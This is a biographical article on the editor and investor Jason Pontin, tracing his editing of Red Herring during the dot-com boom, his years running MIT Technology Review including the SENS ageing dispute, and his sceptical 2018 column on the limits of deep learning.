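# Jason Pontin: technology editor, writer on AI and venture investor

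## His career in outline, and editing Red Herring and The Acumen Journal

Jason Pontin is a British-born journalist and magazine editor who became a venture investor at about fifty. Born in London in 1967, he grew up in Northern California and went to Harrow School and Oxford University in England. He edited Red Herring, a San Francisco business magazine that grew enormous during the dot-com boom, the rush of money into internet companies in the late 1990s. He then ran MIT Technology Review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine, for thirteen years. He now chooses investments for DCVC, a venture firm in Palo Alto, California.

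His posts, in order:

- 1996–2002: editor of Red Herring
- 2002: associate fellow at the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School
- 2002–2004: founding editor of The Acumen Journal, a magazine about the life sciences
- 2004–2017: editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, and from 2005 also its publisher and chief executive
- 2018 to 2020 or 2021: senior partner at Flagship Pioneering, a life-sciences venture firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts; in these years he also wrote a column for Wired's Ideas section
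- 2019 or 2020: co-founder of Totus Medicines, a drug-discovery company
- since March 2021: general partner at DCVC, meaning a senior member who chooses investments and shares in the profits

Sources differ slightly on a few of these dates. The World Economic Forum's *Jason Pontin*, a short biography, and The Believer, a literary magazine he has written for, both give 1996 to 2002 for Red Herring. MIT News' announcement of his hiring, *Pontin joins Technology Review as editor-in-chief*, says he spent "seven years" there, which matches if both the first and last calendar years are counted. The profile on his former employer's site, Flagship Pioneering's *Jason Pontin*, gives no dates for his time at the firm. Biographies give either 2020 or 2021 for his departure, and either 2019 or 2020 for the founding of Totus.

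### A magazine about venture capital

Anthony Perkins, a former banker, founded Red Herring in 1993 and named it after bankers' slang for the prospectus that a company circulates before it first sells shares to the public. The magazine originally covered venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for a share of ownership. A venture firm typically raises a fund from institutions and rich individuals and buys stakes in a few dozen start-ups. The stakes are hard to sell while the companies stay private, so the firm waits until a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up holds an initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Most of the stakes return little, and a few big successes have to make up for the rest. Venture investors want to know early which technologies and founders others are about to believe in, and Red Herring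 sold them that information.

Pontin recalled in *The Next Bubble* (2008), a column he wrote in his later job at MIT, that The Wall Street Journal had called Red Herring the "bible of the boom". Its editors also had literary ambitions. They modelled it on The Economist, with some Vanity Fair for flavour, according to the journalist Kenneth Cukier, whom Caslon's *media circuses* quotes in a history of press coverage of the boom. Ron Recinto, a newspaperman who joined the staff in 2000, described its readers as venture capitalists, chief executives and bankers. He told the reporter Doug Brown, for *Back to Earth* (2002), that he missed writing for "Ma and Pa Kettle".

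The number of those readers grew during the boom, and the number of people who wanted to reach them grew far more. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Dot Com Boom…and Bust*, many investors had come to think that the old rules of business did not apply to the web, and nobody wanted to miss out. Pontin explained the boom with an idea from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further, and the speculation continues until it is reversed, which almost anything can do. Pontin wrote that the dot-com companies had no clearly understood business. They lived on investors' capital and hoped that growing fast would bring profits later.

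Internet companies advertised to grow fast, and their spending began to fund the magazine that covered the boom. Salon's *My dot-com business mags have fallen on me* (March 2000) reported that venture firms had put almost $25 billion into internet companies in 1999, two-thirds more than the year before. Web companies had spent more than $700 million on magazine advertising, about four and a half times the 1998 figure. Publishers usually promised advertisers a fixed mix, often around 45 pages of articles to 55 of advertisements, so editors had to find more articles whenever they got more ads.

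Red Herring ran to 440 pages that March and 488 in April. "Are we too big? Of course, we're too big," Pontin told Salon. His publisher began bringing the magazine out twice a month to make each issue thinner, but one issue still reached 628 pages and weighed more than 1.5 kilograms. His new publisher at MIT cited that issue as an achievement in MIT Technology Review's *We Have a New Editor* (2004).

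Advertising revenue rose from $21 million in 1999 to $87 million in 2000, according to the NZ Herald's *Red Herring magazine closes*. But Pontin wrote in 2008 that the company earned more than $100 million from circulation, advertising and sponsorship in the first six months of 2000. That is hard to reconcile with $87 million of advertising for the whole year, and other accounts put peak total revenue at nearly $100 million a year. The most likely explanation is that he remembered an annual figure as a half-yearly one.

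### Judging the companies that paid

An editor in Pontin's position had to decide which start-ups deserved attention and which were nonsense, but the start-ups also bought ads in his magazine. So did the banks that sold their shares and the technology firms that sold them equipment. Visual Studio Magazine's *Where Are They Now* (2005), looking back on the boom magazines as a group, noted that most of the ads came from technology companies addressing one another, with few real customers involved. A sceptical cover story could cost the magazine money even if it offended no particular advertiser, because most advertisers would have left if enough readers had believed that the boom was hollow.

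Pontin acknowledged this in 2008, writing, "While we issued stern warnings about financial euphoria, we profited from it, too." He called the magazine's favourite phrase, "wealth creation", a polite name for fortunes made on a speculative stock market. The warnings were real. Perkins, the founder, co-wrote *The Internet Bubble* in 1999, and Caslon's history, which is scathing about most of the period's literature, singles it out as prescient. But Pontin's admission leaves open whether warnings in one part of a magazine do much good when several hundred other pages celebrate the companies concerned.

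James Ledbetter, who had worked at the rival Industry Standard, thought the problem went deeper than advertising. In *The Boys in the Bubble*, a New York Times essay from the start of 2003, he named Red Herring among the new publications and said such titles too often acted as "incurious cheerleaders", praising companies without questioning their books. By his account, reporters called venture capitalists and investment bankers because they were often the only people who had studied the industry closely, even though they had a stake in the companies. Ledbetter once quoted a banker's endorsement of a merged online music retailer, and within weeks noticed that the bank had sold all its shares in the company. He resolved never to rely on analysts again, but didn't tell his colleagues or readers why.

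The volume of material made checking even harder. Ledbetter wrote that Red Herring and Business 2.0, another rival, carried so many ads that they reprinted old articles to keep up the proportion of editorial pages. Recinto's case suggests that Red Herring also hired quickly. In September 2000 the magazine flew him from South Carolina to San Francisco on a $2,000 ticket, gave him a free-form round of interviews and offered him a job, although he had never covered technology. Pontin remembers "expensively recruited" journalists from Forbes and the Journal, and presumably he had those as well.

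Readers share some of the blame for the hype. Techdirt's *How The Press Got Caught Up In The Bubble Hype* (2002), summarising a San Francisco newspaper article, described inexperienced reporters sent out to fill pages, and readers who wanted upbeat stories and turned on magazines that printed critical ones.

Salon's *Death of a cheerleader* (2003) defended Red Herring's optimism after the magazine closed, arguing that the technologies had succeeded. The share of American households with a personal computer had risen from under 20 percent in 1990 to more than 65 percent in 2002, and 25 million homes had broadband. The defence is correct about the internet but does not answer Ledbetter's complaint. A reader in 1999 could be right about the web and still lose everything on a particular web company, and a magazine for investors was supposed to help readers tell the companies apart.

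Pontin's own later view is close to Salon's. He wrote that manias destroy capital and people's work, but that railways, cars and aeroplanes all came out of them, and the best companies survive. The same column shows how little the experience helped him pick the survivors. Worried in 2008 about a second web bubble, he pointed to Facebook, which Microsoft's investment had valued at $15 billion even though its chief executive expected the company to lose $150 million that year. Pontin was confident that the best of these ventures would survive, but he did not say which, and he thought nobody had much idea how they would make money, though Facebook went on to do so through advertising.

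### The crash

The Nasdaq, where most technology companies list their shares, peaked on 10 March 2000 and then fell hard. Advertising declined more gradually than in Pontin's column, which says it vanished when the bubble burst. Start-ups kept spending the money they had already raised for some months, and 2000 as a whole was Red Herring's record year. The magazine was still recruiting people like Recinto half a year after the peak, and its first layoffs came a month after he started. MediaPost's *Just an Online Minute on the Flipside* (2000) reported that by December an issue had shrunk to 58 pages, the year's lowest.

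In the figures below, the number of advertising pages for 2000 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Magazines’ Outlook Not So Glossy* (2001). The number for 2002 and the final staff count come from ClickZ's *March is Red Herring's Last Issue*. The 2001 number is derived from the 64 percent fall in advertising pages reported in *Red Herring Seeks Buyers* (2003), from the trade-news site MediaPost. The layoff figures come from MediaPost's *Red Herring Cuts Jobs* (2001) and *Red Herring Communications* (2002). Circulation for 2001 is from Campaign Asia, and circulation when the magazine closed is from the San Mateo Daily Journal.

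| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | At closure, early 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising pages | 3,358 | about 1,200 | 404 | – |
| Advertising revenue | $87 million | – | $15.6 million | – |
| Staff | about 320 (September) | 212 (May) | fewer than 50 (August) | 31 |
| Circulation | – | about 325,000 | – | about 275,000 |

The revenue row probably overstates the magazine's income. Dividing revenue by pages gives about $26,000 a page in 2000 and nearly $39,000 in 2002, and it is hard to believe that anyone paid 50% more for a page in a collapsing market. Such totals often use list prices before discounts, so the real income in 2002 may have been much lower.

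Circulation held up surprisingly well. Between 2000 and 2002 the magazine lost 88 percent of its advertising pages, yet when it closed, its circulation was only about 15 percent lower than in 2001. (Pontin's figure of 500,000 "enthusiastic readers" in mid-2000 presumably includes people who read someone else's copy.) Some of the remaining subscribers had paid in advance and had no reason to cancel. Still, Red Herring closed because readers had never covered more than a small part of its costs and the advertisers who covered the rest were going bankrupt, not because investors no longer wanted to read it.

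Pontin had risen to editorial director of Red Herring, but he took the smaller role of editor-at-large when the company cut 33 people in the summer of 2002, according to PR News' *Three’s a Charm for Red Herring*. He left before the magazine closed. Broadview Capital, a venture capital firm, had taken over the magazine that year, which had been founded to cover venture investors. Broadview's publishing company put it up for sale for $2 million. The owners had once turned down $200 million from Time Inc., MediaPost reported, citing the business-news site TheDeal.com.

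A source inside the company told ClickZ that The Daily Deal, a financial newspaper, had considered buying Red Herring and soon afterwards broke the news that it was for sale. The news alarmed advertisers, and employees believed that without it they might have kept publishing while they looked for a buyer. The magazine closed on 28 February 2003, though Pontin wrote in his column that it had ceased to exist by the end of 2002, which is nearer to the date of his own departure. Alex Vieux, a French entrepreneur, bought what was left for a little more than $100,000, by Pontin's account, and revived the name, first as a website and later in print.

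### The Acumen Journal

Pontin spent part of 2002 at Harvard. In the spring of 2003 he launched The Acumen Journal of Life Sciences, which covered the business, economic and political consequences of discoveries in the life sciences. It took roughly the same approach as Red Herring but applied it to genes and drugs instead of software. Techdirt's *Red Herring Editor Jumps Into New Overhyped Trend* (2003) reported Pontin's claim that he had learned from Red Herring and would not repeat its mistakes, but remarked that this was easy to say so early on.

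Pontin does seem to have addressed the most important mistake, depending on advertising from the industry he covered. Acumen had a patron, Eric Greenberg, who used a fortune from the dot-com years to fund it through Acumen Sciences, a San Francisco life sciences research firm. Greenberg had started Scient and Viant, two internet consulting companies that did not survive the crash. The plans for the magazine were also modest. PR News' *Media Wrap* reported an initial circulation of 30,000, which the publisher hoped to raise to 85,000 by 2004, with five issues planned for 2003 and eight for 2004. It still expected advertising to decide whether the magazine succeeded.

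The journal lasted about a year. The technology writer Om Malik, who described Pontin as a good friend, announced its closure on om.co in *Acumen Journal of Life Sciences has closed*. He was surprised, because the journal had relied so little on advertising. He suggested that the life sciences could not yet support a magazine of their own and that Greenberg could not run a business. The second explanation deserves less weight because it comes from a friend of Pontin's. One reader commented on Malik's post to ask how to get a subscription refunded. Another had met Acumen when it was still a consulting start-up and could not work out what service it sold, which suggests that the parent firm's business was weak from the start.

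Both explanations may be true, and neither depends on a crash in biotechnology shares. At Red Herring, Pontin had relied on hundreds of advertisers, who all ran out of money at the same time. Acumen had one main backer, which spared him the conflict of interest but left the journal with little other funding if that backer stopped paying. The magazine that hired him in the summer of 2004 was backed by a university and already had more than 300,000 subscribers.

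## Running MIT Technology Review, 2004 to 2017

Pontin took over a magazine that belonged to MIT but had its own board and sold its own advertising. Under its previous managers it had grown from an alumni magazine into a newsstand title about innovation. Its circulation had more than tripled to about 315,000 by 2003, although some 95,000 copies went free to MIT alumni. He had to keep it solvent and decide which of the many large claims about technology its readers should believe.

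### From twelve issues a year to six

Pontin first planned to expand the print magazine. In MIT Technology Review's *From the Editor* (2005), which introduced the redesign he had been hired to carry out, he promised 12 issues a year instead of 10 and at least 20 more pages of journalism in each. Roger Black, who had worked on Rolling Stone, designed the new look. Pontin wanted writers who were experts in their fields, and gave the example of Sherwin Nuland, a Yale professor of surgery and National Book Award winner, whose profile of a longevity researcher would run the following month.

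The plan lasted about eight months, until August 2005, when the publisher, Bruce Journey, resigned and Pontin took on his job as well. The magazine went from 11 issues a year to six, according to MIT News' *Pontin named publisher of Technology Review*, and had about 300,000 subscribers and about 400,000 website visitors a month.

Pontin explained his reasons that December in MIT Technology Review's *We're Changing* (2005). Print circulation and advertising revenue were falling, while the cost of finding and keeping subscribers was rising. He thought the trend had hit his magazine harder than most because technology readers had moved to the web early and the magazine had no larger publishing group to share its costs. Advertisers sometimes wanted to buy more space on the website than it could supply. Still, he was halving print output while print brought in more money than online advertising.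 The website, which had mostly republished the magazine, began to post three news analyses a day.

He also dropped all coverage of the business and financing of technology, which had been Red Herring's whole subject, because surveys suggested his new readers didn't want it.

That year, the magazine retracted online stories by a freelance writer after it failed to corroborate them. Pontin said only three of the ten stories it had published were entirely accurate.

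### The tablet app

Apple's iPad went on sale in April 2010, and magazine publishers hoped it would undo some of the damage the web had done to their business. They hoped readers would pay for digital replicas of printed magazines in apps, as they had once paid for paper. The industry's auditors agreed to count these replicas towards a magazine's total circulation, which had traditionally determined its advertising rates. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Publishers Don't Like Apps* (2012), Pontin called the publishers' hopes a "collective delusion" and admitted that he had partly shared it.

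Pontin launched the magazine's own apps in January 2011. News and video were free, and readers paid for a digital replica of the print magazine. He budgeted for less than $125,000 of revenue in the first year, from fewer than 5,000 subscriptions and a few single-copy sales. The magazine sold 353 subscriptions through the iPad and spent $124,000 on outside software development.

Outside development cost $124,000, or about $351 for each of the 353 subscriptions sold, not counting the time of the magazine's own staff. At $25 apiece, those subscriptions would have brought in less than $9,000. Even hitting the target would barely have paid the outside developers in the first year.

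Pontin partly blamed Apple, which took 30 percent of sales made through its store and for a year could not supply the subscriber records that auditors required. He also blamed the extra work of designing for tablets. Because they could be held upright or sideways, designers had to lay out every page twice, and some publishers ended up making six versions of the same issue. Publishers' web developers did not know Objective-C, the language of iPad apps, so the publishers paid outsiders. He thought the most fundamental problem was that stories in apps didn't link to anything, which frustrated readers who were used to the web, however handsome the magazine looked.

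A blogger replied in Revert to Saved's *The future of media on mobile and iPads* that most of this was bad management. The blogger argued that nobody had to support both orientations, since the magazine Tap! worked only upright and was no worse for it. Publishers could also have found out beforehand that apps were real software, and could have built in links and free samples, as some did. The blogger had some sympathy for publishers over the problem of layout, and conceded that Apple had handled subscriptions badly at the start.

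The reply is convincing about Technology Review's app, and 353 subscriptions to one poorly planned product can't show much about apps in general. Pontin had better evidence from Wired, which had far more readers and was one of Condé Nast's most digital magazines. It sold 33,237 digital-only subscriptions in 2011, or 4.1 percent of its circulation. Better execution would probably have spared Pontin some expense and much of the quarrelling in the office, which he wrote had led people to leave, but it seems unlikely that it would have rescued the business.

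### Digital first

He concluded that the magazine should be "digital first", treating the website as the main product and the printed magazine as one of several others. He announced the policy in June 2012, and the relaunch followed on 24 October with a new design and the name MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review (2012) reported that visits to the site had risen 104 percent in a year. Pontin told Adweek, "Print needs to support digital rather than vice-versa now."

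The site became free because, as Pontin explained in Digiday's interview *Technology Review*, a complete paywall had not worked at all and a partial one had cost too much in lost advertising. He would not disclose total revenue but said that about a third of it came from advertising, three-quarters of which was digital. Digital ads therefore supplied about a quarter of the company's income and print ads about a twelfth. By then the American print edition had around 165,000 readers, out of a total audience of about 4 million a month.

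Pontin told the interviewer that he had two main worries. Online advertising prices kept falling, so publishers had to add readers faster than prices dropped. He also disliked depending on advertisers, because a publisher will tell an editor to look after whoever pays. He would have known about that from editing Red Herring in 2000. Yet he made the site free in his relaunch before he had replaced the money readers had been paying. He planned to sell memberships, with benefits such as discounts on events, and he opened a section of the site to articles by advertisers. He promised to keep those articles clearly apart from the journalism, which he said Forbes had failed to do.

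The magazine later limited free access to its site to three articles a month, after which it asked visitors to subscribe. In the year to June 2024, long after Pontin left, its publishing company reported revenue and expenses of $22,299,000 each, according to ProPublica's *Technology Review Inc*, and a quarter of the revenue was contributions. Unlike Red Herring, the company is owned by a university, and it can operate this way indefinitely if the university is willing.

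### "Against Transcendence"

In February 2005, MIT Technology Review published *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, Nuland's profile of Aubrey de Grey, and asked on the cover whether de Grey was nuts. De Grey worked in the genetics department at Cambridge University and believed that engineers could defeat ageing. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), listed seven kinds of damage that build up in the body and proposed a way to repair or get round each.

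In MIT Technology Review's accompanying editorial, *Against Transcendence* (2005), Pontin argued that technologists mostly solve small, separate and often boring problems, but are flattered by science fiction's idea that technology will lift people out of their ordinary selves. He thought technology does the most good when it is "most human in scope" and gives people fuller lives within their limits. In medicine, that meant shortening the sick years at the end of life, which he said responsible researchers on ageing hoped to do. He did not want de Grey's plan to work even if it could, because he thought a world of very old people thinking the same thoughts forever would be terrible.

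Pontin then called de Grey himself a troll, borrowing the novelist Bruce Sterling's joke that people who take transcendence seriously turn into trolls. He described de Grey as a computer-support worker who dressed like a shabby student, had no children and drank too much beer, and whose face at 41 already showed "signs of decay".

Readers were angry, including some who shared Pontin's doubts. In MIT Technology Review's *Letters* (2005), one agreed that defeating ageing was far-fetched and even undesirable, but told Pontin that he had lost his credibility by using insults. Another pointed out that Einstein had been a patent clerk and that Newton had no children. Henry Hirsch, a physiologist at the University of Kentucky, compared reversing ageing to flight before the aeroplane rather than to perpetual motion. In his own letter, de Grey called the editorial "almost comically ad hominem" and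 complained that Pontin had treated mental rigidity, one possible drawback of long life, as a certainty without asking whether it was worse than 100,000 deaths a day.

In a longer response online, *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, de Grey (2005) objected that nobody at the magazine had engaged with his science. He wrote that Nuland had said he would leave the science to others, then asserted near the end that the plan would go wrong, and that the editors had taken Nuland's word for it. De Grey attributed this to a "pro-aging trance" in which most of society made excuses for aging, which it had always assumed it couldn't change.

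By then Pontin had posted an answer to his critics, which a blog preserved as *Pontin responds* (2005). He apologised "if I have offended any of you" and signed off in sorrow and contrition, but he withdrew very little. He called "troll" a literary device. He also questioned de Grey's publications, some of which were letters and commentary, though he acknowledged that a 1997 paper was said to be original. In the April issue he denied that he had attacked de Grey's argument by attacking the person. He wrote that by describing so limited a life he had meant "what does de Grey know?" That question still attacks the argument by attacking the person, and de Grey made the stronger case in his letter.

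### The SENS Challenge

Pontin accepted that somebody should examine the science, and he promised readers that a working biologist of ageing would do it. Several biologists criticised SENS to him in private, but none would do so in public. Cynthia Kenyon, who had greatly extended the lives of laboratory worms, agreed to review it but withdrew within days, according to *Cynthia Kenyon Backs Out*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer life. In July 2005 Pontin offered money instead.

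The Fight Aging! blog post *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge* reproduced Pontin's terms. A molecular biologist working on ageing could win $20,000 by convincing independent referees that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to found, each put up half the prize. Pontin wanted to know whether experts were silent because they thought the plan too silly to spend time on or because they had dismissed it without looking. In a comment under the post, he described himself as ambivalent. He might want an indefinite life for himself and the people he loved, but he doubted that anyone could fix the damage that living does to DNA.

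The magazine received five entries, three of which met the terms. The judges included Craig Venter, who had led one of the efforts to sequence the human genome, Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer. They decided that nobody had won. The magazine published their verdict in July 2006, and the blogger Crabsallover (2010) later reposted it in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* Myhrvold wrote for the panel that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses, which some might find intriguing and others were free to doubt. He personally expected most of de Grey's claims to be wrong. The judges thought the best entry came from Preston Estep and his colleagues, but faulted them for calling SENS pseudoscience without being able to show that it was.

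Pontin paid Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 anyway, and they gave it to a charity for research on ageing. In Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, he described the payment as his gift for a fair and sincere effort. David Gobel, a director of the Methuselah Foundation, told the same reporter that the challengers had lost and should have received nothing.

Estep's team was also dissatisfied. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) traced the problem to a panel that had no experts on ageing. His team had never tried to prove SENS false, which they thought extremely difficult because the plan mixed real science with untested speculation. They had argued that de Grey misreported the evidence, and they offered an example that readers could check. De Grey had cited a mouse study as showing that a certain kind of genetic change slows down with age,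 but by Estep's account, the graphs for normal mice showed it increasing at every age.

Much of this dispute comes from Pontin's wording. The judges asked whether anyone had disproved SENS, and no essay could disprove proposals that nobody had tested. But a plan that can't be proved false may still be unworthy of debate if its author can't be trusted with the evidence. The judges' published summary did not address that charge. The prize also gave de Grey a respectability that the magazine had tried to deny him with its original cover. The Week's *Mr. Immortality* later cited the result as evidence that he might be wrong but was not nuts.

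### Why big problems stay unsolved

Seven years after the editorial, Pontin wrote a more careful essay about the limits of technology, *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012). It was the lead article in MIT Technology Review's relaunch issue, which had Buzz Aldrin on its cover. Pontin had watched the last Apollo launch on television at the age of five, certain that people would live on Mars in his lifetime, and he wanted to know what had happened since.

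Founders Fund, the Silicon Valley firm of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, had already blamed venture capital, which it said had stopped funding ambitious technology and turned to trivial products. Pontin called this hypocritical, since Founders Fund had itself backed a maker of Facebook widgets. He also thought it explained too little. Even at their boldest, venture investors had preferred companies that needed little capital and could be sold or listed within eight to ten years. They had always struggled with biotechnology and energy, and had never funded work on problems that offered no obvious profit. A change in what they funded could not explain the end of the Apollo program, which had employed around 400,000 people and at its peak took more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

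He offered four reasons of his own, each with an example:

- People may choose not to solve a problem. NASA had an outline plan for reaching Mars, but almost everyone thought the money had better uses.
- Institutions may fail. Experts agreed on the policies that would make clean energy competitive, and American politics blocked them.
- The problem may not be technological. The economist Amartya Sen had shown that famines come from political failures in distributing food, and Bengal had produced more food in the famine year of 1943 than in some years without one.
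- Nobody may understand the problem well enough. Cancer turned out to be many diseases, and dementia was still almost a mystery.

Pontin inverted these to give his conditions for success. Leaders and the public must care about the problem, institutions must support the solution, the problem must really be a technological one, and people must understand it. He made the same argument at the TED conference in February 2013, and *Can technology solve our big problems?* (2013) has had about 1.7 million views on TED's site. A columnist in the Bangor Daily News (2012) wanted President Obama to read the essay before his second inauguration.

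Pontin's conditions are a useful check on enthusiasm, but they are less firm than he made them sound. He counted the eradication of smallpox among the triumphs of the period, but doctors had used a smallpox vaccine for about a century before anyone discovered viruses. He dismissed research on malaria vaccines as a vain attempt to fix poverty with technology, though his preferred remedies included mosquito nets, which are also a technology. The World Health Organization has since recommended two malaria vaccines. On energy, he expected no competitive alternatives to fossil fuels in the near future without new treaties or American policy. Within about a decade, power from new solar and wind plants was cheaper than power from new coal and gas plants in much of the world. Government support contributed a lot to that, as he would have predicted, but much of it came from Germany and China, while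 he had looked mainly to Washington and to treaties.

### The annual list, Solve and his departure

Every year the magazine also named ten technologies that it expected to matter. It had published such a list since 2001 as "emerging technologies", and renamed it "10 Breakthrough Technologies" during Pontin's time, although a biography from the Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' bureau, credits him with establishing the list.

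The editors picked the ten technologies without a formula or a public vote. Pontin (2011) told readers that any such list was "partial and subjective", and that that year's, curated by senior editor Stephen Cass, reflected the staff's biases. The editors considered what problem a technology addressed, how it solved it and what effect it would have. Pontin wrote that one choice would supplement web search and strengthen people's habit of looking at things like those they and their friends had already seen, which was a good forecast of life on social media.

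Solve was a conference on the theme of Pontin's big-problems essay. *MIT launches “Solve” to galvanize action on solving the world’s great challenges*, published by MIT News in December 2014, announced a four-day meeting that the magazine would organise the following October. Its four themes were education, health care, energy and resources, and manufacturing and infrastructure. A member of the MIT community chose the problems for each theme, and Brooks, the former SENS judge, chose those for the last. At the opening, which Peter Dizikes covered for MIT in *What we can solve*, Pontin warned that some problems would become unsolvable if people waited too long. He also cited the fall in extreme poverty, from 35 percent of the world's population in 1993 to 11 percent in 2011, as grounds for optimism.

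Later biographies call Pontin the founder of Solve. Announcements from the time describe it as an MIT initiative that his magazine organised, so he probably shares the credit with the university's leaders. Solve continued after he left and changed from a conference into a programme that funds entrepreneurs. MIT Solve (2026) counted more than 100 challenges launched in its first decade.

On 2 June 2017 the magazine announced that Pontin had stepped down, without giving a reason. Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau became chief executive and publisher the same day, and a separate editor in chief, Gideon Lichfield, arrived later that year. The company's publicity has credited both Pontin and Bramson-Boudreau with transforming the magazine. *Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau Takes on Role of CEO and Publisher* (2017) says he turned an old magazine into a multimedia organisation, while her later company biography,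 *Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau*, says she transformed a "respected but niche print magazine". That description is unfair to Pontin, because by his own figures the audience was already overwhelmingly digital in 2012. It is much less clear whether the business could support itself when he left.

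## How he came to write about AI, and his case against deep learning

Pontin wrote about the limits of computers eleven years before he made his case against deep learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans* (2007), a column for The New York Times, he described Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that paid people a few cents at a time for tasks computers could not do. Amazon had paid people for each duplicate they found among its millions of product pages, because Jeff Bezos, its chief executive, said no program could find them all. It later opened the site to other businesses. Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", because the computer sends a task to a human instead of the other way round.

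AWS's *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) used identifying objects in photographs as an example of such work, and noted that children can do it before they can talk. Pontin's magazine had covered the service in *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006), but for the column he tried the work himself. He wrote three titles for an article about annuities, then marked road signs in pictures taken from a vehicle in north London. He earned 12 cents in about a quarter of an hour, or 48 cents an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $5.15. He wrote that to him, as a hidden part of a "hive-mind", it made no sense at all.

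The physicist Steve Hsu quoted that passage on his blog, in *The Mechanical Turk and Searle's Chinese Room* (2007). The philosopher John Searle had imagined people translating Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word of it, and concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Hsu thought Mechanical Turk suggested the opposite, because the whole system did useful work that depended on facts about the world, even though workers like Pontin had no idea what the work was for. The same disagreement, over whether a system that gives good answers understands anything, recurs throughout Pontin's later writing on AI.

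In 2007 Pontin listed images, language and concepts as things computers could not make sense of. Computers got good at images first, partly because of Mechanical Turk. According to the timeline in KubeDojo's *Chapter 38*, researchers used Mechanical Turk workers to clean up ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures published in 2009. A neural network trained on ImageNet set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

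Pontin's job as an editor also included publishing other people's arguments about AI, which are not evidence of what he believed. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks, his magazine ran a 2007 essay by the computer scientist David Gelernter, who thought conscious software was nearly impossible but had high hopes for the unconscious kind. In 2016 it published an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who argued from a survey that few experts saw superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, as a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had only asked when superintelligence would arrive. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", like two-thirds of the others, but was still worried. The magazine printed their reply and Etzioni's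 response to it.

That December he discussed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film with a talking computer, on the podcast Soonish, in *The Full Jason Pontin Interview*. The host, a former colleague, introduced him as a big science fiction fan.

### How deep learning works

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns by changing the strengths, or weights, of the connections. In deep learning the network has many layers of units between the input and the output.

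Suppose a network with one hidden unit and one output unit predicts a taxi fare from the length of the trip. The hidden unit multiplies the distance in miles by 0.5, and the output unit multiplies the result by 3. For a two-mile trip, the hidden unit produces 1 and the network predicts $3. The real fare is $4, so the prediction is $1 too low.

Backpropagation works out how to adjust each weight, starting at the output and going backwards. Raising the second weight by 0.01 would add 1 cent to the prediction, because the hidden unit's value is 1. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would add 0.02 to the hidden unit's value, which the second weight then triples, so the prediction would go up by 6 cents. The first weight has six times as much influence and gets six times the adjustment. If the program raises it from 0.5 to 0.62, and the second weight from 3 to 3.02, the network predicts about $3.74.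 The program then does the same for thousands of other trips. (Real networks also apply a simple non-linear rule at each unit, such as turning negative numbers into zero. Without one, a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer.)

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), used handwritten digits as his example. Each image is labeled with the digit it shows, and training adjusts the weights until each image tends to produce the right label. This is called supervised learning. The ImageNet network of 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from about a million pictures in a thousand categories. MIT Technology Review traced the underlying idea to a 1986 paper on backpropagation by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues.

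### The Wired column

Marcus published his paper on 2 January 2018. He listed ten problems with deep learning and argued that it might be "approaching a wall". Pontin, who had left MIT the previous summer, took up the argument in *Greedy, Brittle, Opaque, and Shallow*, a column that Wired published early that year. The four adjectives summarise the complaints of Marcus and other sceptics. Pontin went through them again in 2019 with Marcus and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had judged his SENS prize, for Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*. Between them, the paper and the interview supply the examples:

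- **Greedy:** Deep learning needs huge amounts of data. Marcus said it could translate English into French because the Canadian parliament publishes its records in both, but would fail for Swahili without a similar collection. (Google had in fact offered Swahili for about ten years, though the point holds for languages with less text.)
- **Brittle:** It fails in unfamiliar situations. Brooks described a stop sign that software for self-driving cars read as a 45-mile-an-hour limit after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it.
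- **Opaque:** It cannot explain its outputs. Brooks said people can give an account of their thinking, and these systems can't.
- **Shallow:** It lacks common sense. An AI system played the Atari game Breakout very well, but a similar one failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Marcus concluded that such systems had never learned what a paddle was.

Marcus also had evidence from language. When researchers added a misleading sentence to short passages, the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems fell from 75 percent to 36 percent.

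Pontin interviewed other sceptics for the column. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told him that even much bigger neural networks, trained on far more data, would not be able to do everything a person can. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said that a self-driving car will eventually encounter something new, and that a robot that has learned to pick up a bottle must learn from scratch to pick up a cup.

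Pontin made three claims that went further than his sources. He wrote that natural language was beyond deep learning, that deep learning would not lead to an AI that reasons abstractly and generalises about the world, and that by itself it was unlikely to automate ordinary human activities. Many other writers shared these views. The physicist Mark Buchanan, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*, doubted that AI would soon converse in a recognisably human way.

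Pontin acknowledged that Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, thought Marcus was wrong, and that Hinton saw no sign of deep learning hitting a wall. Both were among the field's most eminent researchers, but Pontin wrote that most other leaders quietly shared Marcus's doubts, a claim that is hard to check.

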